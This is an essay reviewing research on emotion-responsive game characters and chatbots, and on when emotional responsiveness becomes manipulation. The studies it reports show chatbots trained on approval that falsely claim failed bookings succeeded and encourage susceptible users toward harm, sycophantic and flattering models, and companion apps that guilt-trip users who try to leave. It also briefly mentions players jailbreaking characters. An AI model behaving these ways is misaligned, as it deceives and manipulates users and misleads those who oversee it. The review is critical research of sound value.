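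These characters did not speak or show moods, so the results apply to emotion only indirectly, but they suggest that an odd emotional rule can work if players can learn it. A character who takes offense at every compliment from a stranger is strange but consistent, while one who is offended one day and flattered the next, without giving the player a reason, resembles the characters in the mixed missions.

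Language-model characters often lack this kind of consistency. Mian and colleagues report that these characters routinely contradict themselves within a session and fail to carry the story from one session to the next. For an emotional character, forgetting past events is worse than getting a fact wrong. A player may not notice if an innkeeper forgets the name of a village, but the innkeeper's friendliness makes no sense if he forgets that the player burned down his stable.

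The strongest evidence that memory helps comes from *Generative Agents*, a 2023 simulation of a small town whose characters have long-term memory and can reflect and plan. According to Mian and colleagues, raters found the full system more believable than versions with parts of the memory, reflection and planning removed, and more believable than descriptions written by human crowdworkers. The comparison did not separately test emotional response.

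Mian and colleagues found no shared benchmark for comparing believability between games, and the studies they reviewed use questionnaires that measure different things. So we can't tell from the café game's naturalness score of 5.71 whether Chibitea is more convincing than a character in *Quest of Aivengarde*.

### Delay and talk that leads nowhere

In *Office Whispers*, a virtual-reality puzzle game by Zargham and colleagues, players solve problems by speaking aloud to four language-model characters who differ in age, gender and rank. Players enjoyed the freedom and felt deeply immersed when the characters gave believable replies. Unnatural timing, wrong or inconsistent answers and uninformative talk broke the immersion. The study had no scripted version for comparison, so it is better evidence of what spoils such a game than of how good it is.

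Characters designed to be sensitive are especially at risk of uninformative talk. If a player asks a receptionist where the key is and hears that losing things must be stressful, the answer is caring but doesn't help. In a game with a puzzle to solve, the receptionist is likely to seem not to be listening.

Slow replies can also make a character less believable. In one of the games that Mian and colleagues reviewed, 40% of participants named the wait for replies as a problem. A pause is more harmful before an emotional reaction than before an answer about train times, because it changes what the reaction means instead of just boring the user. A gasp seven seconds after bad news is hard to believe, and a friend who takes ten seconds to say "I forgive you" doesn't seem to mean it.

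Developers often reduce delay by switching to a smaller model, as 14 of the 42 reviewed studies did, but the character can lose its personality as a result. *Killer on Board* is a mystery game that runs a small model on the player's own computer, and its creators found the model too weak to give each character a distinct personality. A chain of emotion makes the choice of model harder because the appraisal takes extra time. The game could cover the delay by immediately playing a prepared reaction, such as a flinch or an intake of breath, while the model composes the words. The reaction would still have to match the feeling that the model then expresses.

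### Characters with endless patience

One emotional flaw of scripted characters is that they never get annoyed. Rennick and Roberts's *Improving video game conversations with trope-informed design* compares conversations in games with research on how people really talk. In many games, the player can demand the same explanation repeatedly, and the character gives it in the same words and tone each time. In *Mass Effect 2*, once the crew member Garrus has run out of dialogue, he tells the player at every visit that he is in the middle of "some calibrations".

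Real people lose patience with repeated questions. Rennick and Roberts cite an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which a man asks his friend Ray how Ray's girlfriend is feeling. Ray, following instructions, keeps asking what he means, and the man soon gets angry and asks whether Ray is sick. Listeners normally help clear up a misunderstanding, and a person who refuses to help seems rude. A game character who answers the same question for the tenth time with perfect calm seems not to have noticed the question or the person asking.

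Rennick and Roberts propose an effort meter that rises with every word a character has to speak. Past a threshold, the character becomes reluctant to continue. Suppose a guide's limit is 100 words and his directions take 30. If the player keeps saying "What?", the guide repeats all 30 words each time and loses patience during the fourth telling. If the player listens and checks with "The hallowed peak?", the guide only has to answer "yes".

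In the 2015 role-playing game *Pillars of Eternity*, the priest Durance similarly ends a conversation after a hidden number of turns, and his patience returns after the party rests.

The effort meter is a proposal based on linguistics, and players would have to try it before anyone could say whether it makes characters more believable. It doesn't estimate sentiment, so it takes little computation and is less prone to error. A designer could add a sentiment estimate, so that an insult used up 20 words' worth of patience and a sincere apology restored 10. But the estimator's mistakes would then affect the meter, and the guide might walk off for no visible reason when a friendly player was being sarcastic.

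Language-model characters can be too accommodating in another way, by letting a player argue them out of their role. A suspect might drop her alibi, for example, because the player asked a clever question. *Conversational Interactions with NPCs in LLM-Driven Gaming* (2024) draws guidelines for designers from player feedback on *Vaudeville*, where players question suspects in their own words. Mian and colleagues count the paper as one of only two studies in their review to raise the problem of players "jailbreaking" characters, or talking the language model into ignoring its instructions.

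Feedback on a commercially released game has an advantage over laboratory ratings because players chose the game and could play it for as long as they liked. But it comes from players who cared enough to comment, who may be the most delighted and the most annoyed.

*Campus Culture Week* provides a little evidence that it helps when characters resist the player. Hsu and colleagues asked players when they had felt most strongly that someone was there. The most common answer was the negotiation, in which the player had to persuade a character to approve the festival's budget, and players usually explained that it felt like playing with real people. Nineteen of the 65 players with scripted characters chose it, as did 17 of the 65 with language-model characters, so it made about as strong an impression in both versions. Choosing one moment out of seven activities is a rough measure, however, and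 the negotiation was also among the most demanding activities in both versions.

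## When responding to feelings becomes manipulation

Every system that responds to sentiment influences how people feel, so influence alone can't make a system manipulative. In a game, a character who won't give way can make a negotiation more absorbing. An app uses much the same technique when it resists a user's attempt to say goodnight, but few users would welcome it there.

Courtesy changes how something is said without trying to change the other person's decision, as when a bot apologises before giving the delivery date. Persuasion tries to change the decision, but openly, with reasons the person can weigh. It can appeal to feelings as long as they fit the facts. For example, a charity's photograph of a flooded village makes people sad about a real flood. Manipulation changes the decision by bypassing the person's judgement, often by arousing a feeling that the facts don't justify. When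 a user was leaving, one companion app replied, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" Logging off does the program no known harm, so any guilt the user feels rests on a false belief.

People usually call something manipulation only when someone intends it, and a program may not have intentions. The word can still apply if a company chose the tactic, or if training rewarded the tactic and the company kept it.

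Three tests help to tell the cases apart:

- **Goal.** Does the adjustment serve the user's goal or only the operator's?
- **Openness.** Would it still work if the user could see what it was for?
- **Endorsement.** Would the user approve of it after a full explanation?

No single test is enough. A shop assistant's smile serves the shop but harms nobody. Lubis wanted her chatbot to improve people's moods, and wanted this aim to be "invisible to the user". That fails the openness test, but most users would probably endorse the aim. Endorsement is the most important of the three tests. It is also the hardest to measure, because it depends on what people would say about something they haven't noticed.

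| System | Goal | Openness | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support bot calms a customer, then fixes the problem | Shared | Nothing to hide | Yes |
| Support bot calms her so that she drops a valid refund claim | The company's | Fails if she notices | No |
| Companion app asks how yesterday's interview went | Mostly the user's | Fairly open | Probably |
| Companion app pleads when she says goodnight | The company's | Works best if she takes the plea as real | Probably not |
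| Game character sulks until the player makes amends in the story | The player's, who wants a good story | Open, because it is fiction | Yes |
| Game character sulks until the player pays real money | The studio's | The story disguises a sales pitch | Probably not |

Whether a sulking character is manipulative depends mostly on how the game uses the emotion. Suppose a squire is hurt because the player forgot his birthday. If a present bought with gold from the last dungeon cheers him up, this is ordinary play. If the only present costs £4.99 in real money, his hurt has become an advertisement, even though the software may run exactly the same affinity score. A clear price makes the sale more open, but the player still feels pressure from an attachment formed for other reasons, and a ten-year-old may not see any difference between the two presents.

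### Training on approval

A system can learn to manipulate users even if nobody designs it to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with a small Meta model that already had safety training. Another language model played the users and gave each conversation the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot to favour replies the simulated users liked, collected new conversations, and repeated this until approval stopped rising.

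In one task, the chatbot had to make a booking, such as a flight, with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure, and they tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted it. After training, the chatbot often told them the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip.

In another task, simulated users told a therapist-like chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as using drugs again. The researchers made 2% of these users approve of being encouraged, while the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and give everyone else sound advice. Among 100 such users, sound advice for everyone pleases 98, encouragement for everyone pleases 2, and giving each user the response they prefer pleases all 100. Training on user approval therefore rewards the chatbot for detecting who is susceptible, a skill that a sentiment-responsive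 system already needs for legitimate purposes.

The remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples had little effect on the harmful advice, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs. Using a second model to discard harmful conversations helped more, but in the booking task the chatbot then lied less and instead steered people away from booking, which is harder to detect. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed because those tests seldom include the kind of user who triggers the behaviour.

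All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues wrote the susceptible ones to be pleased by harmful replies. The experiments show what this kind of training does if such users exist, but not how many there are. The background notes also included hints that these users were gullible, though the effect persisted without those hints.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, with a milder version of the problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

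The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. A similar shift happened in the hotel example, where too much weight on sentiment made the pleasing reply score higher than the correct one. This is the company's early assessment of its own mistake, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the causes.

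Before release, automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the update because of the users' reactions. Training had rewarded the model partly for users' approval, so their approval in the trial was weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

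In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models responded that the writer was not at fault in 51% of them.

In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot designed either to take their side or to be more critical. Those who got the flattering version rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In a companion experiment with invented conflicts, changing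 how humanlike the wording was made little difference, so agreement seems to matter more here than a caring tone.

The study had no comparison group that skipped the chat, so part of the gap may come from the critical chatbot making people humbler. The researchers also measured intentions right after the chat, and some people may have apologised to their friend the next day anyway. Still, this is an almost pure case of failing the endorsement test. People who want an outside opinion on a quarrel don't want one that was decided in their favour in advance, but the participants preferred that kind of opinion when they got it.

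### Warmth and accuracy

A designer could try to avoid all this by leaving users' approval out of the reward and training only the tone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that this has its own risk, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real chatbot conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

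The original models got 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions made more errors, and how many more depended on what the user added to the question.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the chatbot, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |

In the researchers' illustration, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects them, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

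Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models, except the smallest, did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. They gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap in error rates from 7.4 points to 7.0. The researchers also fine-tuned three of the models in the same way on replies rewritten to be cold and concise. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone didn't cause the extra errors. Asking for warmth in the prompt had a similar effect, but a smaller and less consistent one.

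Anger and happiness didn't widen the gap significantly, so the problem is fairly specific to sadness. A system that becomes warmer whenever it detects sadness may therefore make more errors with the people least ready to question its answers. Companies with more elaborate training may avoid some of these errors, and people may rarely combine a personal sorrow with a factual question in one message. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists.

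It would be a stretch to call it manipulation when a warm chatbot tells a sad user that the Earth is flat, because nobody gains from the error. It becomes manipulation when the company knows about such errors and keeps the chatbot warm because warmth brings users back.

### Goodbyes

Commercial pressure is easier to see when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users said an explicit goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% with Flourish, a newer wellness companion. In the longest conversations, the share exceeded half. A company that earns money from advertising or subscriptions has a reason to respond to this sign that a user is about to leave.

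The researchers tested six popular companion apps. For each app, they had GPT-4o write the user's side of 200 short conversations, each with four exchanges and then a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." Two people judged the app's answer to each goodbye, counting it as manipulative if it made the user feel guilty for leaving, hinted at something the user would miss, demanded a reply, ignored the goodbye, or described physically holding the user back.

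Five of the apps gave manipulative answers to 37.4% of goodbyes on average (59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai). Flourish, run by a public benefit corporation, gave none. Flourish's business model may explain the difference, but a single app is weak evidence.

The audit can't show whether anyone designed these replies. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some of those characters may be possessive because their creators or fans wanted melodrama. A language model playing a jealous vampire will probably object when the user goes to bed. The company is still responsible for whether its software lets the character keep objecting once the user steps out of the story.

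To measure the effect, the researchers built a companion named Jessie and had 1,161 people chat with it for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered in one of six ways, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the same exchanges, with a slightly different neutral goodbye, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

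| Jessie's answer to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Extra seconds | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
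| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages after the more aggressive answers. People's ratings of enjoyment explained none of the tactics' effect. Among those who wrote back after a manipulative answer, 75% repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. Some reassured Jessie, while others asked whether it was threatening them.

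The "one more thing" cliffhanger held people longest and did the company no measurable harm. Readers recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but were no more inclined to quit the app or warn others about it. A company that monitored only complaints and cancellations would drop the pleading and the arm-grabbing and keep the cliffhanger.

An extra minute and a half is a small harm, and the participants were paid volunteers talking to an unfamiliar chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues also found that people were as susceptible to the cliffhanger after a 5-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one, so the tactic doesn't need a relationship to work. These results don't show how it affects people after a year of nightly conversations.

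### A month of daily conversations

Emotional reliance means depending on a system for emotional support in a way that harms the user or displaces other relationships. It takes time to develop, so experiments have to last weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral, professional voice, or an "engaging" voice that was more expressive and emotionally responsive. They also assigned each person to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

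At equal amounts of use, people who used the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, and slightly less lonely. Text produced more emotional conversations than either voice, perhaps because people confide more readily in writing than aloud. A classifier judged that the neutral voice failed to offer support in 12.6% of its messages, compared with 8.3% for the engaging voice.

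The condition "at equal amounts of use" matters because use differed. People spent 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Those who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the month, after adjusting for their starting levels. If a voice lengthens conversations, and long conversations do harm, then comparing people with equal use leaves out part of the voice's effect.

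It isn't clear that long conversations do harm, though. People chose how much to talk, and those who were becoming lonelier may have talked more for that reason. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the study had no group that used no chatbot, so the season or the passage of time could explain the drop. Dependence was low at the start, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion analysis of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. Averages across all users may therefore hide the people who matter most here.

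*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a change in the same 981 people that the dependence questionnaires had not captured. At the start and end of the month, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned to personal conversations, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who chose their own topics, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Among those assigned impersonal topics, preferences hardly changed.

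Yet people with personal topics had scored slightly lower on emotional dependence than those with a free choice. Both findings can be true because the dependence questionnaire asks about needing and missing the chatbot, and someone can come to prefer an AI confidant without feeling distress when it is unavailable. Shi and colleagues compare the process to a friendship at work, where colleagues start with a task and later share something personal. Nobody had told ChatGPT to act as a confidant. However, participants reported a preference, and may not have confided any less in their friends.

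A larger British trial controlled the chatbot's manner more precisely. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used activation steering to create five versions of one model, from cold and formal to strongly "relationship-seeking", with jokes, simulated emotion and claims of personal experience. They assigned 2,028 adults to talk with one version each every weekday for four weeks.

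The friendlier versions were more engaging at first, by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but the lead had shrunk to 4 by the twentieth conversation. People's sadness at the end of their conversations, which the researchers used as a sign of attachment, grew over the month, and did so faster with the friendlier versions. These versions also made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this pattern as wanting something more while liking it less, which psychologists associate with addiction.

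They found that pattern in 23% of participants. They estimated that one more person would show it for every 23 people who talked to a friendly version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also about personal matters. Attachment peaked at a moderate level of friendliness, and the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level.

Using a friendly version for four weeks had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. People felt a little better right after each conversation, but this effect also faded. The experiment is the best evidence here that a chatbot's manner causes attachment, because people were randomly assigned to the different versions. It applies to friendliness in general, since the friendly versions weren't designed to adjust to each user's sentiment.

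The evidence on longer-term use is more worrying but comes from weaker study designs. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, 439 of whom answered again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the chatbot predicted lower well-being through less contact with people. However, nearly two-thirds of the original group didn't return. The study also didn't assign people to use the app, so a third factor, such as illness, could have caused both the companionship and the lower well-being. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) quotes a user who felt really sad to be venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else".

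### The case for responding

Much of this evidence also fits a more charitable explanation, that lonely people look for company and a chatbot that listens may be the best they can find late at night. De Freitas and colleagues report from their earlier work that companion chatbots can ease loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reviews studies of companion apps in which some users were both less lonely and more dependent. Any judgment of these apps has to weigh both effects, and a user could reasonably accept some dependence in exchange for feeling less lonely.

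Comparisons with addiction also need care, because an activity can be habit-forming without being manipulative, which makes habit alone a poor sign of manipulation. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

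Cold chatbots can also harm users. On the last day of Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants could choose to say goodbye to their chatbot. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions. A chatbot that ignores sadness also fails to notice when a user is in danger. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which companion apps often gave inadequate or harmful answers to people who disclosed a mental health crisis. Estimating a user's distress to suggest calling a crisis line or a friend easily passes all three tests.

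Responding warmly can also go badly wrong. Shi and colleagues cite the US Senate testimony of the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. According to the family, ChatGPT had presented itself over several months as a closer confidant than his brother. Whatever part the chatbot played in his death, a reply that places the chatbot above a user's family fails the endorsement test, and a warm tone makes it worse.

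The best defence of game characters that play on players' feelings is consent. People pay to be frightened by horror games and to cry at the death of a companion, and they would feel cheated by a villain who reassured them. They agree in advance to be manipulated, in a loose sense, by the designer. The arm-grabbing reply would be good drama in a thriller. But this consent covers only what the player expected when they started, and only within the story. A player who closes the game, types in a card number or mentions a real bereavement has stepped outside the story, and the character's feelings should no longer be used to pressure them. Companion apps blur this boundary on purpose, because their selling point is a relationship that goes on all day.

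### Laws

The European Union's AI Act regulates emotion recognition, but only in systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Since February 2025, the Act has banned these systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission explains in its guidelines on the ban that analysing the content of written text falls outside the definition, although analysing how someone types can fall inside it. A call centre may use software to detect anger in its customers' voices, but not in its employees' voices.

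The definition covers Aura, which watches the user through a webcam, and Sympatheia, which analyses the user's voice, but not a chatbot that estimates the user's feelings more accurately from typed words. Fang and colleagues found that people confide a good deal in writing, so the definition misses much of what a companion app learns about its users.

Text systems still have to obey the Act's general ban on purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause prohibits exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Ninety-eight extra seconds of chat would hardly count as significant harm, but months of pleading with an isolated teenager might, though someone would have to prove the harm. From August 2026, the Act also requires companies to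 make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for AI that imitates human personality and interacts emotionally with people. The EU restricts some kinds of emotion recognition, but the Chinese draft requires providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and to intervene in extreme cases. It prohibits designing a service to replace people's social lives or make them dependent, and requires a reminder after two hours of continuous use. It also requires companion services to be easy to exit and forbids providers to obstruct users who want to leave, which would rule out most of the goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues collected. To comply, companies would have to monitor their users' feelings closely, and assessments made to protect users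 could also help companies sell things.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It applies to systems that remember past conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. Operators must tell users at the start, and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, that they are not talking to a human. They must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts.

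California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to disclose that a companion chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. The law exempts customer-service bots and game characters that talk only about the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit material, so it probably doesn't cover a game character that sulks until the player pays.

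An earlier version of the California bill would have restricted rewards designed to keep users engaged, but legislators removed that part. Both states' laws concentrate on disclosure and emergencies, and neither prohibits an app from pleading with a user who says goodbye, as long as it has made clear that it is an AI. The evidence suggests that disclosure won't do much to protect users from these pleas, since the people who reassured Jessie knew they were talking to a chatbot.

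Shi and colleagues also argue that these laws should clearly cover general-purpose chatbots, where much emotional support now happens by accident, and should address changes over months as well as harm in a single conversation. Their proposals include a notice when a conversation turns from a task to emotional support, limits on what a chatbot remembers from such conversations, and a ban on using these conversations to increase engagement. Nobody has tested whether people would heed the notice.

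### Developers' commitments

After the sycophantic update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality or behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good, and to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It admitted that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of that process. In October 2025 it announced that it was adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's public guidelines for model behaviour, its models should now also respect users' ties to other people and avoid encouraging isolation or reliance.

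Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, sets standards close to the tests of openness and endorsement. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and it lists as a warning sign any attempt by Claude to influence someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable telling them about. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, the constitution says Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

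These documents bind nobody outside the companies, and a company can rewrite them. They are useful mainly as a standard for outsiders to judge a model by. Judging a model is difficult because private conversations are hard to study, and because a system that treats nearly everyone well can pass a general test even if it treats the few most susceptible people badly, as in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

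A team at Carnegie Mellon University is trying two ways around this, according to Lindahl (2026), *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*. The team is studying court documents from cases of alleged harm to trace how ordinary conversations turned into dangerous attachments. It is also developing simulated users with different characteristics, so that developers could see how a chatbot behaves as a relationship deepens without exposing a real person to it.
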